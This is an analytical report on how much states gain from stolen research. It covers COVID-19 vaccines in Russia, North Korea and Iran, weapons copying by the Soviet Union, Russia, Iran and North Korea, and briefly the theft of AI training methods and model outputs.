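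Stolen research was even less relevant to Sputnik V's other difficulties. Only about 36% of Russians were fully vaccinated by mid-November 2021, and Stronski considers public distrust a bigger obstacle at home than supply. Russia had launched the vaccine before completing large trials, and its developers were slow to share data. In September 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) halted its emergency review because of insufficient data and quality problems at a Russian factory. Regulators need results from a manufacturer's own trials and factories, so a competitor's files would not have helped.

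### North Korea's announced vaccine

Suspected North Korean hackers tried to break into at least nine health-care companies in 2020, including Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and AstraZeneca, according to the South China Morning Post's *North Korean hackers tried to steal Pfizer vaccine data*. Some health experts thought the hackers were more interested in selling stolen data than in making a vaccine.

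The best-known accusation is that North Korean hackers stole data from Pfizer, but accounts conflict and the public evidence doesn't settle whether they did. In February 2021, Ha Tae-keung, a South Korean member of parliament, described a closed briefing by the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency. ABC 17 News' *North Korean hackers stole Covid-19 data from Pfizer, South Korean lawmaker says* treats the theft as successful. DW's *South Korea* (2021) describes only an attempt and notes that Ha didn't tell reporters whether it worked. AP's *S. Korea spy agency* reported that the agency denied having named Pfizer or any other company.

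Whether North Korea's attempt to hack Pfizer succeeded may not matter much, because other hackers had already obtained Pfizer data. They broke into the European Medicines Agency in December 2020, and some of the stolen material on the Pfizer vaccine appeared online in January 2021, according to Healthcare IT News' *North Korea tried to hack Pfizer vaccine data, reports say*. North Korean scientists could have read the posted files without hacking anyone.

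North Korea had already announced its own vaccine. On July 18, 2020, its science commission reported that animal tests had gone well and that human trials had started that month. According to The Korea Times (2020), a medical institute was developing the vaccine using ACE2, the protein on human cells to which the virus attaches. This was unusual, since most COVID-19 vaccines use the virus's own spike protein, and it does not suggest a copied Western design. Quartz reported that the commission also said the vaccine's effectiveness would have to be tested abroad because North Korea had no cases.

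Outsiders doubted that North Korea could complete a vaccine. Kee Park, a Harvard Medical School specialist on North Korean health care, had seen medical professionals there give presentations showing they could splice genes. But he told CNN, in a report carried by ABC 17 News, that the country might not be able to manage the later steps. Trials abroad would be expensive and could violate United Nations sanctions. North Korea also relied on foreign donors for established vaccines, such as the tuberculosis vaccine. Pfizer's data would have been especially hard to use, because its vaccine used messenger RNA (mRNA), a technology that only a handful of companies had mastered, and had to be kept at about minus 75 degrees Celsius.

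The most detailed account of what North Korea did with stolen data comes from Daily NK, a Seoul news site that relies on anonymous sources inside North Korea. In 2021 one source said that developers were using manufacturing know-how from recent hacking and had reached the third and last phase of trials, with participants who had suspected COVID-19. If so, the trial could not have shown much, because a vaccine trial normally tests whether healthy people avoid the disease. The source also said that the developers had enough know-how but "don't have the capacity to produce" a vaccine, and that they were under pressure to show results because Kim Jong Un had ordered one.

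In May 2021, Daily NK also reported that scientists at Kim Il Sung University and elsewhere were analysing a small number of Russian and Chinese vaccine samples, hoping to copy them. Russia's embassy had already denied that any vaccines had arrived, since the border was closed. Analysing a vial can show what a vaccine contains, but not how its maker grew and purified the ingredients in bulk.

According to the same report, the authorities sent the hackers themselves to the research centres so that scientists could start analysing the stolen data immediately. If this is true, the files at least reached the right people, but the factories would still have been missing.

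North Korea acknowledged its first outbreak in May 2022. A working vaccine of its own would have been extremely valuable, but the following month Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, said it understood that North Korea had accepted Chinese doses and begun to use them, according to NK News' *Gavi 'understands' North Korea administering COVID-19 vaccines from China*. In September Kim announced a vaccination campaign for November, and NK News' *North Korea finally wants vaccines* raised the question of where the doses would come from. As of March 2023 North Korea had not started a nationwide campaign and had turned down doses from COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, according to BTI, a German index that assesses governments. There is no sign that the vaccine announced in 2020 ever went beyond the reported trials.

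This outcome fits the view that a weak recipient gets little from stolen research, but other factors could also explain it. Nobody outside the country knows whether the developers had useful files. North Korea had sealed its borders, and its foreign trade fell by 73% in 2020, so even capable engineers would have struggled to obtain equipment and materials. The government may not have tried hard, since it was denying that the country had any cases.

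### Iran's own vaccines and the Cuban one

The evidence that Iran stole vaccine research is even weaker. In April 2020, hackers linked to Iran sent a fake login page to an executive at Gilead, the American company that makes the antiviral drug remdesivir, according to The Star's *Iran-linked hackers recently targeted US coronavirus drugmaker, say sources* (2020). The executive worked on legal and corporate affairs, and Reuters could not determine whether the attempt succeeded, Israel National News reported. Iran denied involvement. An Iranian group also targeted fewer than 25 senior medical professionals in the United States and Israel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of U.S. and Israeli medical researchers* (2021). Neither case shows that Iran obtained anything useful for a vaccine.

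Iran is therefore more useful as a comparison case, showing what a state can do without theft. It developed some vaccines itself, made others with foreign partners and bought most of its doses abroad.

Iran's leading domestic vaccine was COVIran Barekat. Its makers grow the COVID-19 virus and then inactivate it, one of the oldest ways of making a vaccine. An official promised a million doses by mid-May 2021, when the vaccine had just begun the last phase of its trials, according to Iran Times (2021). The regulator approved it for emergency use on June 14, but by August 4 Iranians had received only 861,372 doses. IranWire reported that a single plant was making it at the time. Production then grew quickly, and The Iran Primer's *How the World Aids Iran on COVID-19* puts the total at 16 million doses by October 10.

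Iran's health ministry would host large trials of foreign vaccines only if the manufacturer agreed to share its technology, and only Cuba's Finlay Institute agreed. The institute sent 100,000 doses for the trial in March 2021, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran receives COVID-19 vaccine from Cuba* (2021). Iranian regulators approved the vaccine, known in Iran as PastoCovac, on June 30. The Pasteur Institute of Iran, which received the technology, was well prepared because it had already worked with Cuba on a hepatitis B vaccine. *Lessons from COVID-19 Pandemic* describes the new transfer as a success.

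PastoCovac worked reasonably well. In a trial of 23,959 people, Mostafavi, Eybpoosh and colleagues found in *Efficacy and Safety of a Protein-Based SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* (2023) that two doses prevented 49.7% of symptomatic cases. Three doses, the last of a related Cuban vaccine, prevented 64.9% of symptomatic cases and 96.6% of severe ones.

For the final numbers, Jamaati, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Report on adverse events of COVID-19 vaccines in Iran*, counted about 155 million doses of ten vaccines between February 2021 and December 2022. The six that Iranians used most were:

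| Vaccine | How Iran got it | First delivery or approval | Doses given by December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinopharm | Imports from China | Delivery, February 2021 | 124.4 million |
| AstraZeneca | Imports from several countries, some through COVAX | Delivery, April 2021 | 14.4 million |
| COVIran Barekat | Domestic development | Approval, June 2021 | 9.2 million |
| PastoCovac | Cuban technology | Approval, June 2021 | 2.9 million |
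| SpikoGen | Joint development with an Australia-based company | Approval, by October 2021 | 1.8 million |
| Sputnik V | Imports from Russia | Delivery, February 2021 | 1.4 million |

Imports made up about 91% of all doses, purely domestic vaccines about 6%, and vaccines made with foreign partners about 3%. In October 2021, Iran's Food and Drug Organization expected domestic production to end the need for new imports the following month. Iranians used far fewer domestic doses than manufacturers reported making, so the forecast looks reasonable only if one counts doses produced. By that October, manufacturers had reported making 16 million doses of Barekat and at least 6 million of PastoCovac. More than a year later, people had received only 9.2 million doses of Barekat and 2.9 million of PastoCovac. Either many doses were exported or never used, or the manufacturers exaggerated their output.

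Barekat had no foreign partner, but it was approved two weeks before PastoCovac and reached about three times as many doses. It had the backing of Setad, a powerful state-linked foundation, and used a simpler and more familiar method. Cuba, PastoCovac's foreign partner, was a poor country under American sanctions, so it could offer Iran technology but few finished doses. The comparison doesn't show that willing transfer is useless, but it does suggest that in a field where a state is already competent, a partner's help matters less than money, priority and factory space. Stolen files would presumably help even less than a willing partner.

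Iran gained even less from Russia's willing help. Iran's ambassador in Moscow said that local production of Sputnik V would start in April 2021, but it did not, and in October Russia's foreign minister was still discussing how to organize it. Russia had also delivered only 1.4 million of the 60 million doses in a reported purchase agreement. Russia could not make enough second doses for itself, so it had little to spare for Iran.

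Preferring its own vaccines hurt Iran. By mid-July 2021, in the middle of a severe wave, only 2.5% of Iranians had received two doses, according to The Iran Primer's *COVID-19 Delta Variant Hits Iran*. Ghafari, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2023), in *A quantitative evaluation of the impact of vaccine roll-out rate and coverage*, estimated that Iran would have had about 50,000 fewer deaths by April 2022, out of roughly 293,000, if it had vaccinated at Turkey's pace, and about 53,000 more at Bangladesh's pace. Turkey started earlier and moved faster than Iran, though it ended up with a slightly smaller share of its population vaccinated.

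Ghafari and colleagues list the priority given to domestic vaccines among the main reasons for Iran's delay in vaccinating people, along with a ban on American and British imports and slow efforts to secure other supplies. They did not estimate how many deaths each cause accounted for. Iran also lost time by insisting on technology transfer, while Turkey, Bahrain and Argentina took part in trials of inactivated vaccines and received doses earlier. If a government waits for its own vaccine instead of buying one because it has stolen research, the theft can leave its people worse off even if the vaccine eventually works.

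### Remaking Moderna's vaccine without Moderna

No state is publicly known to have tried to build a Western COVID-19 vaccine from stolen files, but a project in South Africa attempted a fairly similar task legally. In June 2021 the WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool, a public health organization backed by the United Nations, chose the Cape Town company Afrigen to lead an mRNA "hub." Afrigen was to develop a vaccine and then teach 15 partners in poorer countries to make mRNA products. Moderna did not share its technology, so the scientists had to work without it.

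An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions for the spike protein inside tiny droplets of fat. To make one, manufacturers produce a DNA template, use enzymes to copy it into mRNA, purify the mRNA and enclose it in the droplets. Researchers at Stanford University had already read Moderna's sequence, the exact genetic instructions in its vaccine, from leftover vials and posted it online. A manufacturer can learn from the sequence what to make, but not how to carry out the steps reliably or in large quantities.

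Afrigen's scientists took only two months to develop their candidate from Moderna's "recipe," according to Health Policy Watch, and had a first laboratory-scale vaccine in January 2022. Petro Terblanche, who runs the company, said that they had started with Moderna's sequence but had developed their own processes "because Moderna didn't give us any technology" (The Express Tribune, *In world first, South Africa's Afrigen makes mRNA Covid vaccine*). Without that technology, the scientists could not be sure that their vaccine matched Moderna's.

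In February 2022 Afrigen expected human trials to begin that November, according to Manila Bulletin's *S. African biotech firm makes Africa's first mRNA vaccine* (2022). In September 2023 it was still working towards a process that could supply early trials. Medicines Patent Pool (2023) reported that by then it had received outside help, including from an American government vaccine laboratory on making the DNA template. The scientists had the complete sequence but still sought expert help with the first step of manufacturing.

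Afrigen received a certificate of good manufacturing practice from South Africa's regulator on May 27, 2026, which allows it to make material for the first two phases of human trials. Cullinan (2026), in *'Failure was Never an Option'*, reports that no other African facility had reached this stage for biological products. The certificate came more than four years after the first laboratory batch and three and a half years after the date Afrigen had set for trials. Moderna injected its first volunteer in March 2020, about two months after the virus's sequence became public, but it had already spent about a decade working on mRNA.

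Lack of skill explains only part of the four years. The pandemic emergency ended in 2023, which removed much of the reason to hurry. Afrigen also had to prepare technology for its partners, who are now working on products for diseases from dengue to cancer. A government willing to skip regulatory steps could have reached human trials sooner, as Russia did. Even with Afrigen's certificate, governments may not buy its products or those of its partners, because they will probably cost more than those of large companies.

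A state that stole Moderna's internal files would have had more information than Afrigen did. The files might include production settings, purification methods and the results of failed experiments, which could have shortened the work that came after January 2022. But Afrigen could buy equipment openly, had the support of several European governments and could ask foreign laboratories for help. North Korea had none of these advantages, and Iran had fewer. Either country would have moved faster than Afrigen only if the stolen files saved more time than it lost by lacking suppliers and advisers.

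## Missiles, drones and warships in Russia, Iran and North Korea

Governments disclose little about how they develop weapons, so outsiders have to use photographs, wreckage, test flights and dates to judge whether a new missile or drone contains stolen research.

Photographs are the easiest evidence to get and to misread. In 2012 North Korea paraded an attack drone that outsiders described as a copy of the MGM-107A, an American target drone. *North Korean Strategic UAV Activity at Panghyon Airbase*, a 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls that description incorrect. The North Korean drone had a wingspan of about 5.3 metres, compared with 3.0 for the American one, and its engine and sensor mountings were different. Aircraft built for the same job also tend to look alike. For example, any drone that has to circle at high altitude for a day needs long, narrow wings. Even a faithful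 copy of the exterior would not prove theft, since photographs of most American drones are public. It would also prove little about performance, which depends largely on the engine, sensors and software.

Wreckage is more informative, because investigators can use recovered parts to establish who built a weapon, roughly when, and whose components it contains, although it is usually harder to tell where the design came from. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), a report by eleven governments, describes how the British group Conflict Armament Research examined a ballistic missile that hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January 2024. The group traced it to North Korea from the Korean letters on its barometers, the pattern of bolts around its igniter, and the devices that steered it by deflecting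 its exhaust. Parts of another missile carried the number 113, which may stand for the year 2024 in North Korea's calendar.

Engineers who develop a missile themselves usually go through a run of failed test flights and fix the causes one by one, so sudden success with a new engine suggests outside help. It isn't proof, because the team may have spent years testing on the ground unnoticed. Dates are most useful for ruling claims out. A theft in 2022 cannot explain a missile that flew in 2021, but a missile that flew in 2023 might have flown then even without the theft.

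Even when analysts combine these methods, they can rarely tell whether a drawing was stolen, bought or brought by a foreign engineer. They usually need documents from inside the program to tell.

### The Soviet commission's own accounts

Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, passed such documents to the West. Weiss (1996) writes in *Duping the Soviets* that Vetrov photographed and supplied 4,000 KGB documents on the collection of Western technology. These documents are a main source for the figures on the Soviet Military Industrial Commission, which reported every year on what its ministries had received and saved.

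By the commission's count, Western material saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. The Office of the Secretary of Defense ranked the twelve industries involved by how much Western hardware they received and how many rubles they saved:

| Industry | Rank by hardware received | Rank by rubles saved |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 1 | 4 |
| Chemicals | 2 | 10 |
| Petroleum | 3 | 9 |
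| Communications equipment | 4 | 3 |
| Aviation | 6 | 2 |
| Armour and electro-optics | Below 6 | 1 |

The chemical industry received almost 4,000 pieces of hardware and saved very little. The armour industry received fewer and saved the most, although Soviet tank technology was already about as good as the West's or better. According to the American analysts, the armour industry was using foreign technology to strengthen an already strong position. This matches the East German statistics, in which stolen items were worth most to the industries closest to the West German level.

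The commission's counting method could also explain part of the ranking. Its figures probably covered salaries, bonuses and some testing, but not capital costs. A chemical plant that started using a Western machine right away could have gained a good deal without saving any money on research.

A single machine could sometimes save a great deal of development work. In the early 1980s the Soviet electronics industry asked for an American device, made by Fairchild, for testing memory chips. Soviet engineers copied its design concepts, which saved several hundred person-years of development, and they could also use the original to help copy Western chips.

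The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), by an American expert panel, was more cautious about the Farewell papers. It found "no persuasive analysis" of what the technology was worth to Soviet research, and the panel was not convinced by a study the Defense Department had commissioned on the question. The panel judged that the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and was not catching up.

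The Soviet Union might have fallen further behind without foreign technology, so a constant gap does not rule out a benefit, as East German electronics showed. The panel thought that reliance on imported and often outdated technology could instead have widened the gap, but it accepted that many Soviet weapons in service were as modern as Western ones. Military factories had priority for the country's money and talent, so they could probably use foreign designs that civilian factories could not.

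The panel doubted that copying worked for products such as advanced chips, where success depends more on the manufacturing process than on anything visible in the chip. American companies had needed great care and considerable time to duplicate their own products at foreign subsidiaries, even though those subsidiaries had all the equipment and every detail of the process. The main exceptions were a few machines that make other machines possible. The standard example was the precision grinder for ball bearings, which the Soviet Union had bought legally.

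The Office of the Secretary of Defense similarly judged that Soviet basic research was sound, but that the country had trouble turning an advanced device into military equipment its factories could produce in quantity. This also helps explain why stolen documents saved years of research without shortening the time it took to field a weapon.

American officials also learned from Vetrov's papers what Soviet collectors still wanted, and arranged for them to receive flawed chips and designs. A country that depends on stolen technology is exposed to this kind of sabotage.

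### Russian hackers in American defence companies

Russia has continued to steal weapons research, but without another source like Vetrov, it is much harder to know what it gained. CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, issued the warning *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks* (2022) with the FBI and the National Security Agency. It covers intrusions between January 2020 and February 2022 at companies cleared to work on military projects, including missiles, aircraft, surveillance and communications systems. Hackers stayed inside several networks for at least six months. In 2021 they took hundreds of documents from one company about its products, its staff and its dealings with other countries.

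The stolen files were unclassified, but they included export-controlled technology and plans for American weapons. The agencies said Russia may be able to use the files to speed up its own development, adjust its military plans and choose people to recruit, but they did not name a Russian weapon that had benefited. None has been publicly identified since.

That silence is weak evidence of failure, because new weapons take years to develop and nobody outside Russia can inspect the design files. If Vetrov had not leaked the Soviet records, outsiders might never have learned what Soviet radar designers gained from documents on the F-18.

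Wreckage from Ukraine shows one limit on what Russia can do with American designs. Investigators who took apart Russian missiles and drones found hundreds of kinds of Western electronic components, which Russia had bought, often through intermediaries. American engineers design weapons around components they can order easily. A Russian engineer with the same drawings would have to smuggle those components or redesign the system around others. Russia can use files on schedules and communications plans without any such components, so the military-planning uses that CISA mentions may have helped Russia sooner than any technical ones.

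### North Korean hackers at a Russian missile company

North Korea's missile program grew out of Soviet designs, so its engineers may find Russian files easier to use than American ones. Microsoft found that 14% of recorded North Korean attacks on foreign defence industries targeted Russian organizations, a larger share than for any other country, according to *Evaluating Russian Support for North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, a 2026 paper from the British defence think tank RUSI.

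The best-documented victim is NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a company near Moscow. It was the leading developer of Soviet cruise missiles and also worked on intercontinental missiles and satellites, according to The Record. The break-in became public because someone in the company's IT department uploaded information about it to a server that security analysts monitor, according to GZERO Media's *North Korea hacked who now?*, which summarizes Reuters' reporting.

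In *Comrades in Arms* (2023), Hegel and Milenkoski of the security company SentinelOne used the hacked company's leaked emails to reconstruct the intrusion. They found that one North Korean group had compromised the email server. Malware from another, Lazarus, was on the internal network and could take full control of infected machines. The servers that controlled the email attack were active from November 2021 until the day in May 2022 when the company noticed the intrusion, so the hackers were evidently watching closely. Hegel and Milenkoski could not tell whether the two groups were cooperating or had received the same assignment separately.

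The emails prove the hackers had access to a first-rate missile company for months, but they don't show which missile files the hackers took. North Korea announced advances in its ballistic missiles in the months after the break-in, and Reuters found it unclear whether the two were connected, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

The break-in at NPO Mashinostroyeniya cannot have given North Korea the idea of sealing fuel inside liquid-fuelled missiles at the factory, which saves the slow and visible work of fuelling them before launch. The company has long experience with such missiles, but North Korea announced that it had adopted a similar method when it tested its Hwasong-8 missile in September 2021, about two months before the hackers' servers became active. The break-in could still have helped with the details, such as how to stop corrosive fuel from damaging the tanks. Markus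 Schiller, a missile engineer who has studied foreign help to North Korea, told Reuters that plans alone would not get the country very far.

### Stolen submarine and destroyer files

North Korea has also stolen from shipbuilders in South Korea. In April 2016 hackers broke into Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, which built submarines and destroyers for the South Korean navy. A South Korean member of parliament disclosed in 2017 that the hackers had taken about 40,000 documents, about 60 of them classified. The member suspected that the files had helped North Korea launch missiles from submarines.

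The theft is more likely to have helped North Korea with later submarines, or with working out how to detect and avoid South Korean ships, than with the submarine missile that flew about 500 kilometres in August 2016. That flight came four months after the theft, which gave the suspicion some basis. But North Korea had been testing the missile since at least 2015, and four months is very little time to find the right papers, understand them and change a missile.

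In 2023, South Korea's intelligence service reported another series of attacks on shipbuilders by North Korean hackers. CISA's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (2024) describes how a group called Andariel moved from destructive attacks to stealing defence, aerospace and nuclear information.

In April 2025 North Korea launched the *Choe Hyon*, a destroyer of about 5,000 tons and by far its largest modern warship. A second destroyer tipped over the following month at a launch attended by Kim Jong Un, because its stern slid down the ramp before its bow. Workers refloated it within weeks. South Korean shipyards know how to launch a large hull safely, but that knowledge lies mainly with the people who do it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of either ship came from stolen files. South Korean officials also suspected Russian help, because an air-defence weapon on the first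 ship's deck resembled the naval version of Russia's Pantsir.

### Drones that look American

In July 2023 North Korea unveiled two large drones that resemble the American Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone, and the Reaper, which carries missiles. CSIS says only the outer shape is similar, and disagrees with the press, which often calls them clones. The surveillance drone, the Saetbyol-4, is about 12 metres long, compared with 14.5 for the Global Hawk, and also looks like a Chinese drone. The Saetbyol-9 is about 9 metres long, compared with 11 for the Reaper. CSIS doubts that either has sensors and communications comparable to the American ones, but treats both the measurements and this judgment as provisional.

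Copying a proven shape probably saved North Korean engineers some wind-tunnel tests and a few failed designs. They did not need to steal anything to do this, because many pictures of both American aircraft exist. The resemblance is also useful as propaganda, because it suggests abilities the drones may not have.

The difficult parts have taken longer. Kim announced in January 2021 that the design of new attack and reconnaissance drones was complete. Five years later, in February 2026, satellites photographed both types at Panghyon air base. CSIS's *North Korean UAVs at Panghyon* concludes from changes to their airframes and weapons that they were probably still prototypes. North Korea still seems to be planning for more of them. It began building seven large hangars at the base in mid-2024 and displayed both drones at the air force's 80th anniversary in November 2025, as Majumdar reported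 for the defence publisher Janes in *North Korea's air force displays new capabilities*.

The Saetbyol-4 could be useful to North Korea even if it is a poor imitation of the Global Hawk. If it works well enough to patrol near the border with South Korea, CSIS expects North Korea to get a much broader and more timely picture of what is happening there.

North Korean hackers are still looking for drone technology. *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025), by the Slovak security company ESET, describes attacks on three defence manufacturers in Central and Southeastern Europe. The hackers offered employees attractive but fake jobs and sent them a job description with an infected program for reading it. According to SecurityWeek, at least two of the companies were heavily involved in drones, and one of those made critical components. One target also helped supply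 small unmanned helicopters, a type North Korea is developing.

ESET suspects that the hackers mainly wanted proprietary designs and manufacturing know-how. It points out that North Korea has relied heavily on reverse engineering and stolen designs for its drones, which gives theft a larger role than CSIS's comparison does. The attacks came too late to explain the aircraft North Korea displayed in 2023. They fit better with a program that has settled on the shapes of its drones and is now struggling to build their internal parts.

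### Where North Korea's missile engines came from

The longest argument about North Korean copying concerns a rocket engine. In 2016 North Korea tested its Musudan missile eight times, and only one flight succeeded. In March 2017 it showed a different, more powerful engine on a test stand. A missile with that engine flew successfully in May, and in July another flew far enough to count as intercontinental.

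That August, Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, argued that no country could have made such an advance so quickly on its own. The new engine looked like a version of the RD-250, a Soviet design linked to factories in Russia and Ukraine. Elleman concluded that North Korea had probably obtained engines on the black market. The Ukrainian manufacturer denied any involvement, and American intelligence officials told reporters that North Korea could probably make such engines itself.

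There is some evidence for all three possible sources: documents, people and hardware. North Korea certainly sought documents, since Ukraine arrested two North Koreans in 2011 for trying to photograph secret papers on missile technology. RUSI writes that after the Soviet collapse North Korea often tried to recruit former Soviet nuclear scientists, with moderate success, and in 1992 Russian police stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to Pyongyang. The speed of the change in engines suggests that North Korea obtained Soviet hardware, but somebody had to modify the engine, because the Soviet version fed two combustion chambers from one pump, while the 2017 version had a single main chamber.

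Files alone are the least likely explanation for North Korea's sudden success. Rocket engines are hard to build even from good drawings, because the pumps and chambers have to survive extreme pressure, heat and vibration. A few complete engines, or a few people who had built them, would explain it better. North Korea's own contribution has probably grown since. It has kept flying missiles with engines of this family, including a much larger missile in 2022, which would be difficult if it still depended on a small stock of smuggled parts.

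Theft and purchase can overlap, as they did in a later case. Between 2016 and 2020, according to RUSI, a scientist in Russia supplied an official at North Korea's embassy in Moscow with handwritten instructions for making solid rocket fuel. The official also received a computer drawing of a Soviet nuclear-capable cruise missile. A scientist who writes for a customer can tailor the instructions and may be able to answer questions afterwards. But the official was also looking for tools to make rocket motors and the re-entry vehicles that protect warheads. North Korea had already flown a solid-fuelled missile from a submarine in 2016, so the instructions would have improved an existing program. It first flew a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile in April 2023.

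### The American drone that Iran captured

On December 4, 2011, Iran captured a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, which gave it an unusually good opportunity to copy the aircraft. Iran claimed to have taken over the drone's controls, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

Engineers can measure and test a captured aircraft, but they can't learn from it how the maker cured the materials, which tolerances matter or why earlier versions failed. Engineers who have only a stolen file might find this information in it, but they would have no sample to check their work against.

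In 2014 Iran unveiled its own version of the RQ-170, and it has since displayed several aircraft with the same flying-wing shape. CSIS describes the Shahed 171 Simorgh as a copy of the RQ-170. In February 2018 Israel shot down a smaller related model, the Saeqeh, that had entered its airspace from Syria. Israel recovered the wreckage and identified the drone as a model based on the RQ-170.

The flight proved that Iran had built more than a mock-up, and an Israeli air force general called the drone advanced. Israel also said that its forces had tracked the drone from take-off, so its stealthy shape did not keep it hidden on that flight. Less is known from the wreck about the sensors, data links and radar-absorbing materials that made the original valuable, because Israel has published little about them. Iran had been building drones since its war with Iraq in the 1980s, so it had the experience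 to use the airframe. It probably would not have chosen a flying wing so soon without the American one.

Copying was much easier when the weapon was simpler and the state copying it had a stronger industry. In 1958 a Sidewinder, an American air-to-air missile, hit a Chinese fighter and lodged in it without exploding. China passed the missile to the Soviet Union, which had its own version, the K-13, in service by about 1960. The Sidewinder had few moving parts, and Soviet engineers had already developed air-to-air missiles. They learned a good deal about missile design from this one missile.

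### Iran's drone production in Russia

The Shahed-136, Iran's most influential drone, draws little on the RQ-170. It is a small, cheap propeller aircraft that flies to a target and explodes. Investigators who examined wrecks in Ukraine found that its engine was closely related to a German one, the Limbach L550E, so this drone also relied partly on copied hardware. But Russia did not have to copy the drone, because Iran agreed to transfer production to Russia.

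Russia began firing the drones at Ukraine in September 2022, and that November Russia and Iran agreed to make them in Russia. The factory is in Tatarstan's Alabuga industrial zone. According to leaked contract documents, the plan was to build 6,000 drones by September 2025. Russian workers would first assemble Iranian kits, then make the airframes themselves, and finally produce most of the drone with little Iranian help. Iran also trained Russian staff.

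Production began in 2023 and exceeded the plan. In September 2025 Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 2,700 of these attack drones a month, as well as cheaper decoys. Russian engineers had also changed the warhead, made the drone harder to jam and built a jet-powered version. By then they needed far less from Iran, though the drones still contained foreign electronics and Chinese parts.

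Before the factory opened, Russia already had hundreds of complete Shaheds and one of the world's largest aerospace industries, so its engineers could surely have copied the drone. It instead paid Iran for kits, technology and training, which suggests that even a highly capable state expected Iran's help to save time.

### Russian help to North Korea

North Korea has received a different kind of help in return for supplying Russia's war. South Korean military intelligence estimates that North Korea delivered about 33,000 containers of military goods between August 2023 and February 2026, according to the Polish study *Strategic Opportunism*, published by PISM. RUSI puts the total supplied at hundreds of ballistic missiles and launch systems, 15 million artillery shells and 16,000 soldiers.

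The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that Russia has supplied North Korea with at least one vehicle of the Pantsir air-defence system since November 2024. Russia also sent jamming equipment and showed North Korea how to operate what it had delivered. This equipment is more modern than the old Russian systems North Korea had in service. Russian instructors also taught North Korean troops to use drones and artillery.

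Russia's most valuable help to North Korea may be information about how North Korea's own missiles perform. Russia fired at least 100 of them at Ukraine in 2024, while North Korea launched just over 120 ballistic missiles in tests between 2006 and 2017. According to one of the governments in the monitoring team, Russia reported back on the missiles' performance, and their guidance improved. Ukrainian officials told Reuters in early 2025 that the missiles had been missing their targets by one to three kilometres but were now landing within 50 to 100 metres of them.

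Engineers trying to correct their own missile need to know where it went and what went wrong. Hackers could not have stolen this information from another country, because that country's files describe its own missiles. The improvement could also have come partly from better parts or from Russian crews who had learned to operate the missiles, and the public reports don't separate these causes.

In April 2026 Kim opened a memorial with the names of more than 2,200 North Korean soldiers who had died fighting for Russia, according to ISDP (2026), a Swedish institute. ISDP argues that North Korea's army is changing its methods because its soldiers fought amid small attack drones. CSIS expects this experience, including exposure to Iran's Shahed drones, to influence future North Korean drones. Ukraine's military intelligence chief said in June 2025 that Russia had also agreed to help North Korea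 produce its own Shahed-type drones.

Russia is less certain to have shared its most sensitive technology. In October 2024 South Korea's defence minister thought North Korea was very likely to ask for help with small nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles, satellites and missile submarines, but Russia may not have agreed to any such request. RUSI notes that Russia could turn against North Korea's nuclear program again if the war ended and Russia wanted better relations with the West. One advantage of theft over a partnership is that the thief keeps the stolen files even if relations change.

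Nothing that Iran or North Korea is publicly known to have made from hacked files comes close to the output at Alabuga or the improvement in North Korea's missiles. The comparison is somewhat skewed against theft, because the Shahed is far simpler than a stealth aircraft or an intercontinental missile, Russia was spending heavily on the war, and governments announce partnerships more readily than they admit to using stolen designs. The clearest successes without the owner's help are still the Soviet K-13 missile and the Soviet radar based on F-18 documents. In both cases the material went to engineers who already built similar equipment and had factories ready to produce it.

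## Stolen AI training methods and copied model outputs

A thief can take training methods, outputs or weights from an AI developer. Training methods are the recipes, code and experimental results that show how to build a model. Outputs are the model's answers, which another developer can use to train its own model in a process called distillation. Weights are the finished model. Of the three, methods are most like the weapon designs that Soviet spies collected. A lab that has only methods or outputs must still train a model itself.

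Most public accusations concern copied model outputs, probably because a company can see in its own logs who has been querying its models. But hackers and insiders can also take algorithmic secrets and training data, as Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee.

### What a thief needs to use a training method

A training recipe might specify the shape of the model, the mixture of text it learns from and how fast its weights should change. Following it is still difficult. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. Chips fail, the model's error rate can suddenly jump, and a bug can make the model slightly worse without stopping the run. Engineers then have to decide whether to wait, return to an earlier saved copy or change a setting. Because the recipe records what worked on the owner's chips and data, a thief with different ones has to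 change some of it and may not know which details matter.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American think tank RAND, concludes that a stolen training method is valuable only to those with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. Some methods take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, and others exist partly in researchers' heads. A weak recipient could still sell a stolen method or use it to fix one particular weakness.

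Knowing a rival's methods doesn't seem to remove the need for experiments. Chinese AI companies can read a great deal of published research and hire people who have worked elsewhere, yet MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

However, some of the most important ideas in AI are short. Experts at RAND's workshop said an overheard phone call could give away the attention mechanism, the idea behind nearly all current language models. Capable teams can also rebuild a method from very little information. Epoch AI notes that a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

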